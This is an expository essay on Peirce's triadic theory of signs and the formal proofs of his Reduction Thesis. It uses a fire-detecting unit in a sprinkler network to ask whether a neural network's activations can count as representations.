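# Peirce's triadic account of representation and the internal states of learned models

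## What are a sign, an object and an interpretant?

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician and philosopher, was one of the founders of semiotic, the general study of signs. His central claim about signs is that representation joins three things: a sign, the object it stands for, and an interpretant. The interpretant is a further sign, action or habit that the sign produces and that is directed at the same object. Peirce also held that no combination of two-place relations can replace this three-place one.

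Suppose a unit inside a trained artificial neural network is active whenever there is a fire in front of a camera. People who study networks often say that such a unit "represents" fire. On Peirce's account, that statement involves a sign, an object and an interpretant. The observation covers only the unit and the fire, which would be the sign and the object, so it doesn't establish whether the unit stands for the fire or merely correlates with it.

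### Peirce's definitions

Peirce redefined the sign throughout his life. Marty (1997) collected several dozen of his definitions, dated from 1865 to 1911, and they do not all agree.

Peirce's earliest published account of the interpretant, in *On a New List of Categories* (1867), concerns comparison. He imagines somebody looking up the French word *homme* in a dictionary and finding *man* beside it. There, *man* represents *homme* as representing the same two-legged creature that *man* itself represents. Peirce called such a mediating representation an interpretant because it does the job of an interpreter, who reports that a foreigner is saying the same thing that he himself says. The two words must represent the same object. If *homme* merely reminded a reader of the English word *home*, *home* would be an effect of *homme* but not its interpretant, because it represents something else.

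Peirce's best-known definition of a sign dates from about 1897 and appears in the posthumous *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994). A sign is "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". It creates in that person's mind an equivalent or more developed sign, called the interpretant. The words "in some respect or capacity" matter because a sign signifies through only some of its features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives the example of a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is a sign of moles because of the physical connection between moles and mounds of that type. Its colour hardly matters, since that depends on the soil.

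Peirce used different wording in a 1908 letter to Victoria Welby, an English writer on meaning. An object determines a sign, he wrote, and the sign determines an effect upon a person, called the interpretant. The object therefore determines the interpretant indirectly. He then took back the words "upon a person", calling their insertion "a sop to Cerberus", meaning a concession. He had added them because he despaired of making his broader conception understood.

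That broader conception has to be partly reconstructed. Max Fisch, a historian of Peirce's thought, argues in *Peirce's General Theory of Signs* that the sop was a lapse from talk of signs into talk of psychology. His main evidence is a 1902 grant application in which Peirce promised a definition of the sign that would refer to human thought no more than the definition of a line does. In that definition, which mentions no person, a sign, A, brings its interpretant, B, into the same sort of correspondence with an object, C, as A has with C.

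An interpreter is whoever or whatever interprets a sign, such as a reader, and the interpretant is what the sign produces in that interpreter, such as the reader's thought. This distinction lets the theory apply to things that are not people, though how far is less clear. Around 1902 Peirce used "representamen" for anything that fits the general definition, and kept "sign" for those with a mental interpretant. His example of a possible representamen without a mind was a sunflower that, just by turning toward the sun, became fully able to reproduce a sunflower that turned in the same way. But he added that thought is "the chief, if not the only, mode of representation". Three years later he gave up "representamen" as a "horrid long word" and used "sign" for everything it had covered.

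Peirce changed his mind about what an interpretant can be. In the 1860s he held that every interpretant is a sign, which needs another interpretant, and so on without end. In 1904 he wrote to Welby that, taking "sign" in its broadest sense, an interpretant need not be a sign. In a 1907 manuscript he allowed that a meaning can be a feeling or an existing thing or fact. Anyone who counts a physical action as an interpretant has to rely on these later texts.

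In an 1873 text that Marty reproduces, Peirce wrote that to be a sign of the wind's direction, a weathercock must have some distinguishable character of its own and a real physical connection with the wind, so that it turns when the wind turns. Anything that meets both conditions is fit to become a sign and is at least a symptom. But it is not a sign until somebody uses it as one, which for Peirce meant that a mind interprets it. A unit that merely goes up and down with fires would be a symptom by this standard.

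Peirce later relaxed the demand for actual use. In the text of about 1902 that contains the sunflower example, he says that a thing becomes a representamen as soon as it is fully capable of determining an interpretant, whether or not it ever does. On this view, a closed book can be full of signs, and perhaps a network can be too, even if nobody has connected its outputs to anything.

### The object as presented and the object as it is

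From about 1902, Peirce distinguished a sign's dynamic object from its immediate object. A 1906 manuscript draft, hosted on the transcription site FromThePage, describes the dynamic object as the object as an independent agent that determines the sign. The immediate object is, roughly, the object as the sign presents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone striking a half-full fuel tank. The tone shows that the tank isn't full, but not how much fuel is in it. Here the immediate object is a less-than-full tank, and the dynamic object is the actual level of fuel.

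In that case the sign is only incomplete, but signs can also be wrong. Ransdell (2007), in *On the Use and Abuse of the Immediate/Dynamical Object Distinction*, argues that the distinction is useful for explaining how. If we could identify a sign's object only as "whatever this is a sign of", the sign could never fail to be a sign of it, and misrepresentation would be impossible. We therefore need an independent way to identify the object. Suppose an orange tarpaulin flaps in low sunlight and the fire unit activates strongly. If the unit is a sign, it presents a fire in front of the camera, but the actual object there is a tarpaulin.

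Ransdell sees a difficulty with putting it so simply. Peirce also held that objects generate their signs, and the tarpaulin raised the activation. The unit then seems both to be and not to be a sign of the thing that produced it. Ransdell advises looking for two lines of representation that somebody has treated as one. For the fire unit, one line would lead from the tarpaulin to today's activation, and the other from earlier fires to how the system uses the unit. The mistake is to treat a product of the first line as if it belonged to the second. He also warns against drawing this distinction without a concrete reason to suspect an error.

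Peirce says that a sign can tell us about its object but cannot acquaint us with it. In his example, two men stand on a shore, and one remarks that the vessel out there carries only passengers. If the other sees no vessel, he first learns that there is one in the part of the sea he does see, and only then can he take in the information about its passengers. An interpreter must therefore already have some acquaintance with a sign's object from another source, and it is not obvious what would give a network such acquaintance with fire.

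### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce also sorted signs by how they connect with their objects. An icon signifies by likeness, as a portrait or a diagram does. The likeness may be only in the relations among parts. He counted an algebraic equation as an icon because its layout exhibits relations among quantities. An index signifies because its object actually affects it. Weathercocks and raps on the door are indices. A symbol signifies because a rule or habit leads people to interpret it in a certain way. Ordinary words are symbols. The sound of "fire", for example, neither resembles burning nor results from it.

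Icon, index and symbol are aspects of signs more than separate categories, as *Peirce's General Theory of Signs* stresses, and one sign can have several of them at once. A photograph looks like its object, but Peirce classed it with the indices because light from the object physically forced the likeness, point by point. A weathercock is also partly a likeness, since it takes the same direction as the wind.

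If the fire unit is a sign, it looks most like an index. Mistaking "goes along with" for "stands for" is easiest with an index, because its connection with its object is so obvious. Peirce did not think the connection was enough. He gave two reasons why a weathercock is an index of the wind's direction. The first is that the two are really connected. The second, which concerns the interpretant, is that we are made so that a weathercock pointing in some direction draws our attention to that direction.

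### Networks and activations

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps that turns input numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a camera frame, into output numbers. The steps are arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input.

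A simplified unit with two inputs illustrates this. One input measures how orange the frame is and the other how much it flickers, with weights 2 and 3 and a constant of −2.5. A fire with orange 0.9 and flicker 0.7 gives 1.8 + 2.1 − 2.5 = 1.4, so the unit's output is high. A tarpaulin hanging still, with orange 0.9 and flicker 0.1, gives 1.8 + 0.3 − 2.5 = −0.4, which the unit sets to zero. When the same tarpaulin flaps in the wind, with flicker 0.6, the total is 1.1 and the output is high again. In a real network, a unit's inputs are seldom this easy to name.

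Training sets a network's weights. Engineers start with random weights, run a batch of examples through the network and compute a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the wanted outputs. The training program uses calculus to find which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes these changes and repeats the process with the next batch, often millions of times. A unit in a middle, or "hidden", layer therefore comes to respond to whatever made the loss go down. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input.

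Language models work on the same principle, with text in place of pictures. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each layer of the network then updates these lists, and at every position it can use information from earlier positions. From the last list, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "The smoke came from the", it might give "fire" a probability of 0.3 and "chimney" 0.2. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. In training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token was "fire", with a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.74 bits. Developers usually train the model further, for example on sample conversations. Such a model has thousands of activations at each position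 in each layer, so a candidate for a sign is more often a pattern across many units than a single unit.

A camera in a warehouse sends frames to a small network that controls a sprinkler. Engineers trained the network on recorded frames, each labeled with whether the sprinkler should have opened. During training, one hidden unit came to activate strongly when fire is in view. Its activation raises the network's output, and when the output passes a threshold, a valve opens and water falls on the floor below.

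### Covariation

Two quantities covary when they change together. Correlation is one measure of this, and mutual information is a more general one. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the engineers check a hundred different frames from the warehouse, half of them with fire, and count how often the unit is high.

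| | Unit high | Unit low |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 45 | 5 |
| No fire | 5 | 45 |

For fire *F* and unit *U*, the mutual information is

*I*(*F*; *U*) = Σ *p*(*f*, *u*) log₂ [ *p*(*f*, *u*) / ( *p*(*f*) *p*(*u*) ) ],

where the sum runs over the four cells of the table. Every row and column adds up to a half, so chance alone would put 0.25 in each cell. The two large cells contribute 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) ≈ 0.76, and the two small ones 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ −0.23. The total is about 0.53 bits. Before anyone looks at the unit, the question whether there is a fire carries one full bit of uncertainty, and the state of the unit removes a little over half of it. A perfect detector would score 1, and a unit with 25 frames in every cell would score 0.

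This number leaves out much of what people mean by "standing for". It is symmetrical, so the fire carries as much information about the unit as the unit does about the fire, yet people don't say that the fire stands for the unit. It also does not identify errors. The five false alarms in the original table lower the score, but the result would still be 0.53 bits if the two columns were swapped, so that the unit was low on 45 of the fire frames and high on 45 of the others.

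Mutual information doesn't identify the fire as the object either. The frame completely determines whether the unit is high, and the unit is high on half the frames, so its mutual information with the frame is one bit, nearly double its mutual information with the fire. If a state stood for whatever it covaried with most, the fire unit would stand for the frame instead of the fire.

In another 1873 manuscript in Marty's collection, one of Peirce's requirements is that something about the sign vary with its object as a result of real causation. The table alone does not establish even this, since two things can vary together because of a common cause. The warehouse unit would meet the requirement, because light from the fire reaches the camera and drives the activation.

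### Who plays which part in the warehouse?

As a first attempt, we can say that the sign is the unit's high activation on a given frame. The object is the fire in front of the camera. The interpretant is the opening of the sprinkler, an action that the activation produces and that is in some sense aimed at the fire. Each part of this assignment is open to dispute.

The object of the unit's activation could be the fire, but it could also be smoke, orange flicker or the pattern of pixels. The frame is arguably itself a sign, since it is a photograph of the fire. In that case the activation might be an interpretant of the frame as well as a sign of the fire. Peirce's theory allows this because one thing can fill different roles in different relations.

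The interpretant is harder to identify. It could be the valve's opening, or the activations in later layers that lead up to it. It could also be the thought of an engineer who sees the unit on a screen and concludes that there is a fire. If only the engineer's thought qualifies, the unit is like the weathercock, which in the 1867 paper represents the wind to the person who understands it. The network would then contain things that people can use as signs, but nothing in it would be a sign to the network. If somebody disconnects the valve and the screen, the unit becomes only a symptom under the 1873 text, but under the text of about 1902 it might still count as a sign because of what it could do.

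Without its reference to a person, Peirce's 1908 definition seems to fit the sprinkler. The fire raises the activation, which opens the valve, so the fire indirectly opens the valve. But the definition seems to fit dominoes too, since the first knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. Either the second domino is a sign of the first, or "determines" in the definition has to mean more than "causes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the latter view. It interprets determination as the setting of constraints on what can succeed as a sign of the object, but admits that Peirce's notion is "by no means clear".

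The 1902 definition also requires the valve's opening to have the same sort of correspondence with the fire as the activation has. One can argue that it does, since the valve also responds to fires, and a night watchman could infer from a wet floor that there had been one. An equally good argument is that water from a pipe does not stand for anything, and that purpose and habit, which Peirce introduced elsewhere, are missing.

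Peirce's most general answer to the domino problem concerned the form of the sign relation. In a 1903 lecture draft, available on FromThePage as *MS 464-465 (1903)*, he describes a sign as something, A, that denotes a fact or object, B, to an interpretant thought, C. He adds that relations among four or more things are compounds of triadic ones. But the triadic relation of a sign, he had written the year before, does not consist in any complex of dyadic relations. The domino case can be broken down into two pushes, each a dyadic relation. If the relation among the fire, the unit and the valve can be broken down in the same way, then by Peirce's standard the unit is not a sign, however well it tracks the fire.

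## What does the Reduction Thesis say, and is it proved?

Whether the relation among the fire, the unit and the valve can be broken down depends on what counts as breaking a relation down. Scholars call Peirce's general claim about this the Reduction Thesis. Under its irreducibility clause, some triadic relations cannot be built from one- and two-place relations alone, and under its reducibility clause, every relation with four or more places can be built from triadic relations alone.

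Koshkin (2022), in *Is Peirce's Reduction Thesis Gerrymandered?*, traces the thesis to an 1870 paper in which Peirce stated it with little argument. Peirce defended it for the rest of his life because it supported his view that there are exactly three fundamental categories. If the thesis holds, three-place relations add something that two-place relations lack, and four-place relations add nothing further.

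In the modern proofs, a relation is a set of ordered lists. Hereth and Pöschel (2011), in *Peircean Algebraic Logic and Peirce's Reduction Thesis*, use the example "John loves Mary", where the pair (John, Mary) is a member of the relation of loving. Because order matters, (Mary, John) is a different pair, which may or may not also be a member. A monad is a relation whose members are single things, and a dyad is one whose members are pairs. The members of a triad are lists of three things, and those of a tetrad are lists of four.

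### Gifts and sales

Peirce starts his argument with pairs before moving to triads. In *The Triad in Reasoning*, he points out that no separate descriptions of A and B add up to the fact that A is taller than B. Even "A is tall, but B is short" relates the two through the word "but".

In *A Guess at the Riddle* (1887–88), Peirce makes a similar argument about giving. If A gives C to B, then A enriches B, B receives C and A parts with C. But all three could happen without A giving C to B. A might leave B some money and lose C on a train, and a stranger might then hand C to B. Peirce says the three dual relations make a gift only if they are "welded into one fact".

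In an invented example, two people give presents to two others in two successive years, and every present is either a pen or a copy of the same book.

| Giver | Recipient | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | book | pen |
| Ann | Cal | pen | book |
| Dee | Bob | pen | book |
| Dee | Cal | book | pen |

In both years, each giver gave something to each recipient. Each giver gave one book and one pen, and each recipient got one book and one pen. The lists of giver–recipient, giver–gift and gift–recipient pairs are therefore the same for both years, although every row of the table changed, so someone who had only the pairs could not tell the years apart.

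Peirce thought that relations with four places were different. His example is "A sells C to B for the price D". He splits it into two facts: A makes a transaction, E, with C, and E is a sale of B for the price D. (His letters change jobs on the way, so that C starts as the goods and ends as the buyer.) With names, Ann sells a horse to Ben for fifty dollars if there is some transaction that Ann makes with Ben and that is a sale of the horse for fifty dollars. In symbols,

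*S*(*a*, *b*, *h*, *p*) ≡ ∃*t* [ *M*(*a*, *b*, *t*) ∧ *V*(*t*, *h*, *p*) ],

where ∃*t* means "there is some *t* such that" and ∧ means "and". Both relations on the right have three places. The transaction *t* links them but is not one of the four things that the finished relation is about.

Peirce explains why the same treatment fails for gifts by counting blanks. A triadic term such as "giver" is like a form with three blanks. If we take two such forms and write the same letter in one blank of each, four blanks are left. If we do this with two dyadic forms, only two are left, as many as each form started with. He compares triads to three-way forks in a road. A network of roads with enough forks can have any number of ends, but straight roads laid end to end never have more than two.

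Peirce also argued more briefly that the idea of combination involves threeness, since a combination depends on the parts it brings together. In *The Irreducibility of the Categories*, he gives even "A and B" as an example and compares it to the equation *Z* = *XY*, which has three variables. If he is right, anyone who combines dyads has already used a triad. But this argument would settle the matter without examining any particular relation, and in the text of 1887–88 he sets it aside and relies on the example of the gift.

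Peirce thought some relations among three things were reducible. In a story he remembered from childhood, a merchant throws away a date-stone, which happens to hit and kill a genie's son. Peirce saw two independent facts here and called such a triad degenerate. If the merchant had aimed at the son, the aiming would have connected the merchant, the stone and the son in one fact.

Koshkin notes that Peirce was inconsistent about what makes a relation degenerate. Sometimes he meant that its parts merely coexist, and sometimes that it can be reduced by any available means. Modern authors usually mean that the relation is a Cartesian product of relations with fewer places, so that any member of one part can go with any member of the other. "*x* is a parent of *y*, and *z* is left-handed" is degenerate in this sense, because *z* can be any left-handed person, whoever *x* and *y* are. From here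 on, "degenerate" has this formal meaning, which the date-stone example does not fit.

### Two ways to reduce a gift to pairs

In 1886 the English mathematician Alfred Bray Kempe published a theory of mathematical form, from which Peirce drew an apparent counterexample to his own thesis. According to Koshkin, Peirce discussed it in 1892. The idea is to bring in the act of giving, *x*, as a further thing:

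*G*(*a*, *b*, *c*) ≡ ∃*x* [ *G*₁(*x*, *a*) ∧ *G*₂(*x*, *b*) ∧ *G*₃(*x*, *c*) ].

Here *G*₁ means that *a* is the giver in *x*, *G*₂ that *b* is the gift in *x*, and *G*₃ that *c* is the recipient in *x*. All three are dyads, yet together they lose no information. In the example of the presents, there would be four acts in each year, and listing the giver, gift and recipient in each act would be enough to restore every row of the table.

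Peirce objected that this analysis does not represent how we get the abstract idea of an act from the concrete ideas. But Skidmore pointed out in a 1971 paper, which Koshkin discusses, that the sale needed an abstract transaction in the same way. If introducing an act conceals a triad, then introducing a transaction may conceal a tetrad, which puts the reducibility clause in doubt. If neither conceals anything, Kempe's method has reduced giving to dyads, and the irreducibility clause is false.

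Set theory offers another reduction. Leopold Löwenheim in 1915 and W. V. Quine in 1954 treated a triple as a pair that has another pair as a member. For example, we can treat the pair (Ann, book) as a single object, *t*. Three dyadic facts then describe the gift to Bob: Ann is the first member of *t*, the book is the second member of *t*, and *t* stands in a further relation to Bob. Quine never said this refuted Peirce, but other philosophers did.

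The act and the pair are each a newly introduced thing that occurs three times in its formula, once in each dyad. The transaction in Peirce's analysis of the sale occurs only twice, and later defenses of the thesis depend on this difference.

### The valency rule

From 1896 Peirce developed the existential graphs, a system of diagrams for logic. In the draft of *Lowell Lecture III* (1903), he describes a quality as a spot with one tail and a dyadic relation as a spot with two. Joining two tails connects the spots. He says that connecting one- and two-tailed spots this way never produces a graph with three tails, however many spots we use.

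The first modern proof appeared in 1981, in Herzberger's *Peirce's Remarkable Theorem*. As Koshkin describes it, the proof concerns a simplified version of the graphs called the bonding algebra. The main operation is the bond, which connects one place of a relation to one place of another, says that the same thing fills both, and removes both from the list of open places. If relations with μ and ν places are joined by λ bonds, where λ is at least 1, the number of places in the result is

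κ = μ + ν − 2λ.

By this valency rule, each bond uses up two places, one on each side. Two triads with one bond between them leave 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 places, as in the sale. Two dyads leave 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. A dyad and a monad leave one, and two monads leave none, which makes a complete sentence such as "something is both round and red". Bonding two relations with at most two places each therefore gives a relation with at most two places, and the same limit applies to any further bonds. Bonding two places of a single relation only lowers the count, and negating a relation or reordering its places doesn't change it. Monads and dyads therefore never yield a triad. Triads can yield relations with any number of places, since each triad added with a single bond raises the count by one.

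Herzberger himself called this "too neat to be true". The bonding algebra has no triple junction, the point at which Kempe's three dyads would all meet in one act. But it also has no way to put relations side by side without joining them. Three monads cannot even produce "*x* is tall, *y* is rich and *z* is left-handed". Nobody would call that relation genuinely triadic, so the valency rule must exclude more than it should.

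### Teridentity

By 1903 Peirce had a better answer to Kempe. He argued that the triple junction, which he had earlier left out, was itself a triadic relation.

In *Lowell Lecture III*, Peirce gives the example of seeing a man on three days. On Tuesday he recognizes the man as the one he saw on Monday, which he is willing to call a direct experience of identity. On Wednesday he recognizes Tuesday's man and concludes that this is also Monday's man. He argues that the identity of all three is never experienced directly and can only be concluded from two premises, and that drawing a conclusion from two premises is also a triadic relation. The argument is about how we come to know an identity, so it is weaker as an argument about the identity itself.

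Peirce later called this relation teridentity. In *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism* (1906), he finds it in a graph of the statement that a fabulist is laughing while being beaten. The same man is the fabulist, the one laughing and the one being beaten, so three lines of the graph have to meet. As a set, teridentity contains only the triples (*x*, *x*, *x*).

The American philosopher Robert Burch made teridentity central to the system he published in 1991, Peircean Algebraic Logic. The system has bonds, negation and reordering, and it includes teridentity as a basic relation, *I*₃. With *I*₃ available, Koshkin explains, we can rewrite Kempe's formula so that every link is an ordinary bond:

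∃*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ [ *I*₃(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) ∧ *G*₁(*x*₁, *a*) ∧ *G*₂(*x*₂, *b*) ∧ *G*₃(*x*₃, *c*) ].

There are still three dyads, but now there is a triad as well. The pairing construction also contains a triad, because one and the same object must have Ann as its first member, have the book as its second, and be related to Bob. Writing the same letter *t* in three places asserts this threefold identity without naming it.

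Defining teridentity from ordinary identity, as *x* = *y* and *y* = *z*, uses *y* twice and also keeps it as one of the three open places. A bond cannot do this. If we bond the two occurrences of *y*, then *y* drops out and only *x* = *z* is left, which is a dyad.

Teridentity is also important to the reducibility clause. Two copies joined by one bond give the four-place identity, three copies give the five-place identity, and so on. The act, transaction or other intermediary in a reduction can therefore connect any number of dyads, and teridentity is the only triad required.

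Burch also allowed relations to be placed side by side, but only in the last step of a construction. Since only that step can break the valency rule, every triad that can be built from monads and dyads in his system is a Cartesian product. The reducible triads in the system are therefore exactly the degenerate ones.

### Is the thesis gerrymandered?

Skidmore suspected in 1971 that restricting the operations on relations could save Peirce's thesis, but would make it an artifact of those operations. Conarroe, who is more sympathetic to Peirce, made the charge directly in a 2020 dissertation. As Koshkin quotes it, a critic can say that the graphs are "gerrymandered in a way to ensure something like the Reduction Thesis holds".

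Burch more or less granted the point in 2021. In his view, Peirce and Quine were both correct, because whether the Reduction Thesis holds depends on which means of construction we allow.

The thesis fails under at least one natural set of operations. In 1970 the computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed that databases store relations as tables, with a column for each place and a row for each member. One of the standard operations on such a table selects the rows in which two columns have the same entry and keeps only one of those columns. This turns two occurrences of a variable into one open place, which is what defining teridentity from ordinary identity requires. Codd was designing a storage system, so he is unlikely to have chosen the operation to make a philosophical point about Peirce's categories.

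Burch holds that an operation covertly introduces a triad if his own system needs a triad to express it. Koshkin considers this criterion circular, because any harmless operation that Burch left out of his system will fail it. One such operation drops a place from "*x* gave *y* to *z*" to get "somebody gave *y* to *z*". Burch's system needs teridentity to express this, but only because it uses teridentity to construct the monad "is something". One can also construct teridentity from the five-place identity by bonding two of its places, but nobody concludes that teridentity is therefore five-place.

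### Koshkin's reply

Koshkin allows every operation that a formula of first-order logic can express. This is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", in which "all" and "some" range over individual things. But he requires the formula to show explicitly how repeated variables are connected. If a variable under ∃ occurs three or more times, each occurrence gets its own letter, and an identity relation with one place for each occurrence connects them. If a variable that marks an open place occurs *n* times, with *n* at least 2, each occurrence again gets its own letter, and an identity relation with *n* + 1 places connects them to the open place. A variable that occurs exactly twice under ∃ is an ordinary bond and needs no change.

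Written out this way, "*x* = *y* and *y* = *z*" contains teridentity, so it no longer reduces teridentity to anything simpler. Codd's operation and the pairing construction also contain teridentity.

His theorem for formulas built with "and" and "some" is that no non-degenerate triad reduces to monads and dyads once the formula is explicit. The proof represents the formula as a graph in which each relation is a point, each bond is a line between points, and each open place is a loose end. If the graph fell into separate pieces with the loose ends divided among them, the triad would be a Cartesian product, which we have assumed it is not. So the graph is connected, and there are paths from one loose end to each of the other two. These paths begin along the same line, since only one line leaves a loose end, and they have to part somewhere. At the point where they part, one line comes in and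 at least two go out, so that point is a relation with three or more places.

A count gives the same result and extends it. Suppose the explicit formula contains *m* monads, *d* dyads and *t* triads, and the relation it defines has *n* places. Counting each loose end as a point, the graph has *n* + *m* + *d* + *t* points. A connected graph has at least one line fewer than it has points, and every line has two ends, so

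*n* + *m* + 2*d* + 3*t* ≥ 2(*n* + *m* + *d* + *t* − 1).

This simplifies to *t* ≥ *n* + *m* − 2. A connected formula for a three-place relation therefore contains at least one triad, and one for a four-place relation contains at least two, the number Peirce used for the sale.

A follower of Quine could reply that a repeated variable is only a piece of notation that Koshkin has decided to call a relation. Koshkin answers that the repeated variable does exactly what an identity predicate would do, and that renaming a predicate does not eliminate it. The two sides agree about which formulas are true but disagree about what to count as an ingredient. Koshkin's position seems stronger, because the repetition carries information. If the three occurrences of the act in Kempe's formula could be different acts, the formula would mean only that Ann gave something, that somebody gave the book and that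 Bob received something.

Awkwardly, the theorem implies that the domino relation is formally irreducible. In "*x* knocks over *y*, and *y* knocks over *z*", *y* occurs in both dyadic clauses and is also one of the three things the relation is about, so the explicit formula contains teridentity. The relation is not degenerate either, since in a long row the first and second dominoes go only with the third. The relation between the merchant, the stone and the genie's son is irreducible for the same reasons. Peirce called that case degenerate because the two facts were independent, which is a different test. The domino relation becomes dyadic only if the middle domino is left unspecified, as in "*x* knocks over something that knocks over *z*". The chain from the fire through the activation to the valve has the same form as the dominoes, so if the unit differs from a domino, the formal test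 does not detect the difference.

### Measuring triadicity

Koshkin also proposes a measure of how much triadicity a relation contains, called positive ternarity. It is the smallest number of triads in any explicit formula for the relation that uses only "and" and "some" and is built from relations with at most three places. Monads and dyads score 0, and a non-degenerate triad scores 1. A non-degenerate relation with *n* places scores *n* − 2 if the domain, the collection of things under discussion, is large enough to supply the acts or other intermediaries.

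He admits that this measure is crude, because every non-degenerate triad gets the same score as teridentity. For a finer measure, he uses mutual information. He gives every member of the relation the same probability, divides the relation's places into two groups, and calculates the mutual information between the groups. He does this for every possible division and keeps the lowest value. A degenerate relation scores 0, because the two groups are independent in at least one division.

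The first year's presents score one bit. The mutual information between any two of the three columns is zero, so knowing the giver, for example, does not help anyone guess the recipient or the gift. But any two columns together determine the third, so each of the three divisions gives one bit. Someone who looked only for correlations between pairs would conclude that giver, recipient and gift were unrelated.

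### Negation and finite domains

"Or" and "not" complicate the proof. Once we allow "or", a non-degenerate relation can be reducible. An example is "*x* is tall, or *y* is rich, or *z* is left-handed". This relation is non-degenerate because it is not a Cartesian product. If *x* is short and *y* is poor, then *z* has to be left-handed. Its positive ternarity is 1, but with "or" we can write it using three monads, no triads and no repeated variables.

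Koshkin therefore uses a stricter condition. He calls a relation disconnected if some formula for it divides its open places into groups with no predicate or chain of predicates linking them, and connected otherwise. The argument about graphs then shows that no first-order formula, once made explicit, reduces a connected triad to monads and dyads.

The proof must still show that connected triads exist. Teridentity is one if the domain is infinite. Any disconnected triad is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives, each a Cartesian product. If teridentity were equivalent to such a list, finitely many alternatives would cover infinitely many triples, so at least one would cover both (*a*, *a*, *a*) and (*b*, *b*, *b*) for two different things *a* and *b*. Since the parts of a product can be recombined, that alternative would also cover a mixed triple such as (*a*, *a*, *b*), which does not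 belong to teridentity.

This argument fails on a finite domain. If only *a* and *b* exist, we can define teridentity by listing its members:

(*x* = *a* ∧ *y* = *a* ∧ *z* = *a*) ∨ (*x* = *b* ∧ *y* = *b* ∧ *z* = *b*),

where ∨ means "or". Each of the six parts is a monad, since "is *a*" has only one open place, and no part links *x*, *y* and *z*. The finite case matters for networks, because an activation stored in a computer can take only finitely many values. The formula is still not a real reduction. Each of the three variables occurs twice, so the explicit version uses teridentity three times in order to define it once. But that leaves open whether some cleverer formula might succeed.

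Hereth and Pöschel proved that teridentity cannot be built from monads and dyads alone. They used Burch's system but dropped his restriction, so that relations may stand side by side at any stage of a construction. Burch's own proof doesn't work without the restriction. They first published their proof in 2006. It starts from an arbitrary triad built from monads and dyads without teridentity. They show that this triad is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives, each consisting of monads and dyads attached to the three places. They also show that any two monads attached to the same place are nested, meaning that one of them is true of everything the other is true of. Most of the proof shows that bonds preserve this nesting.

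Dyads can link places only in twos, so at least one of the three places has only monads attached to it. Suppose it is the first, and that the triad contains (*a*, *a*, *a*) by one alternative and (*b*, *b*, *b*) by another. The monads at the first place are nested, so either *a* meets the requirement in *b*'s alternative or *b* meets the requirement in *a*'s. The triad then also contains (*a*, *b*, *b*) or (*b*, *a*, *a*), so it is not teridentity. The proof works on every domain with at least two things. It also shows why the list of members above fails. "Is *a*" and "is *b*" are not nested, so no permitted construction produces that pattern.

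The reducibility clause also has difficulties with finite domains. On an infinite domain, we can code two things as one. With whole numbers, for example, we can code the pair (3, 4) as 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, and no other pair gets that code. We can then replace a four-place relation with a three-place relation whose last place holds the code, plus the triad that connects each code to its pair. Repeating this reduces a relation with any number of places to triads. A finite domain may not have enough things to serve as codes. According to Koshkin, Herzberger found a non-degenerate tetrad on a domain of three things that no bond between two triads produces, although four triads are enough. If "or" is allowed, we can always build a finite relation by listing its members, but this usually takes a great many triads. Nobody knows whether "and" and "some" alone are enough for every finite relation.

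### What is settled

Mathematicians have proved both clauses of the thesis for first-order logic, provided that threefold identity (teridentity) counts as a triad wherever it occurs. Without that condition, *x* = *y* ∧ *y* = *z* refutes the irreducibility clause. Whether teridentity can be reduced to dyads depends on which operations are permitted.

| Permitted operations | Do monads and dyads yield teridentity? |
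|---|---|
| First-order logic, with repeated variables free of charge | Yes |
| Codd's operations on tables | Yes |
| Herzberger: bonds between two places at a time | No, and they yield no other triad either |
| Burch: bonds and negation, with relations side by side only at the end | No |
| Hereth and Pöschel: the same, with relations side by side at any stage | No, on any domain of two or more things |
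| Koshkin: first-order logic, with repeated variables written as identities | No |

The operations permitted in the last two rows no longer look chosen to protect the thesis, which answers most of the gerrymandering charge. The rest of the charge concerns the condition about identity. Anyone who accepts that condition has to apply it to dominoes as well as gifts.

Koshkin takes "genuine" to mean irreducible, but no general test exists for telling from a triad's members whether it is genuine. The proofs do not cover operations beyond first-order logic, such as the one that turns "parent" into "ancestor". They also do not deal with signs. Peirce connected triads to signs through a separate premise in *Lowell Lecture III*, that every genuine triadic relation involves meaning.

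## Does being irreducibly triadic make something a representation?

In 1903 Peirce sketched a proof that the idea of meaning cannot be reduced to the ideas of quality (what a thing is like on its own) and reaction (one thing acting on another). The proof has two premises. The first is that dyadic relations alone cannot express a triadic relation, and the modern theorems support this as long as threefold identity counts as a triad. The second is that every genuine triadic relation involves meaning. The theorems do not bear on this premise, because they concern only sets of triples.

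Peirce can conclude that meaning is irreducible without claiming that every genuine triadic relation involves meaning. The conclusion follows if meaning is itself a genuine triadic relation and dyads cannot express such relations. In the lecture draft on FromThePage, Peirce seems to conflate the broader claim with the claim that meaning is triadic. He writes that every genuine triadic relation involves meaning, "as meaning is obviously a triadic relation". That is like arguing that every animal that lays eggs is a bird because birds lay eggs. The broader claim matters for networks because anyone who finds an irreducible triad among a network's activations, and concludes that something there must be a sign, relies on it.

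### Peirce's arguments for the strong claim

Peirce's first argument starts from physics, where all forces, he says, appear to act between pairs of particles. If so, such forces acting on pairwise conditions could never produce a fact that takes three things to define. His example is the difference between right and left. Your right hand is the one toward the east when you face north with your head up, so the definition needs three directions. Chemists of his day could make substances that rotate polarized light to the right or left only from other substances that already did so. Peirce thought brute force could not have produced the first such substance.

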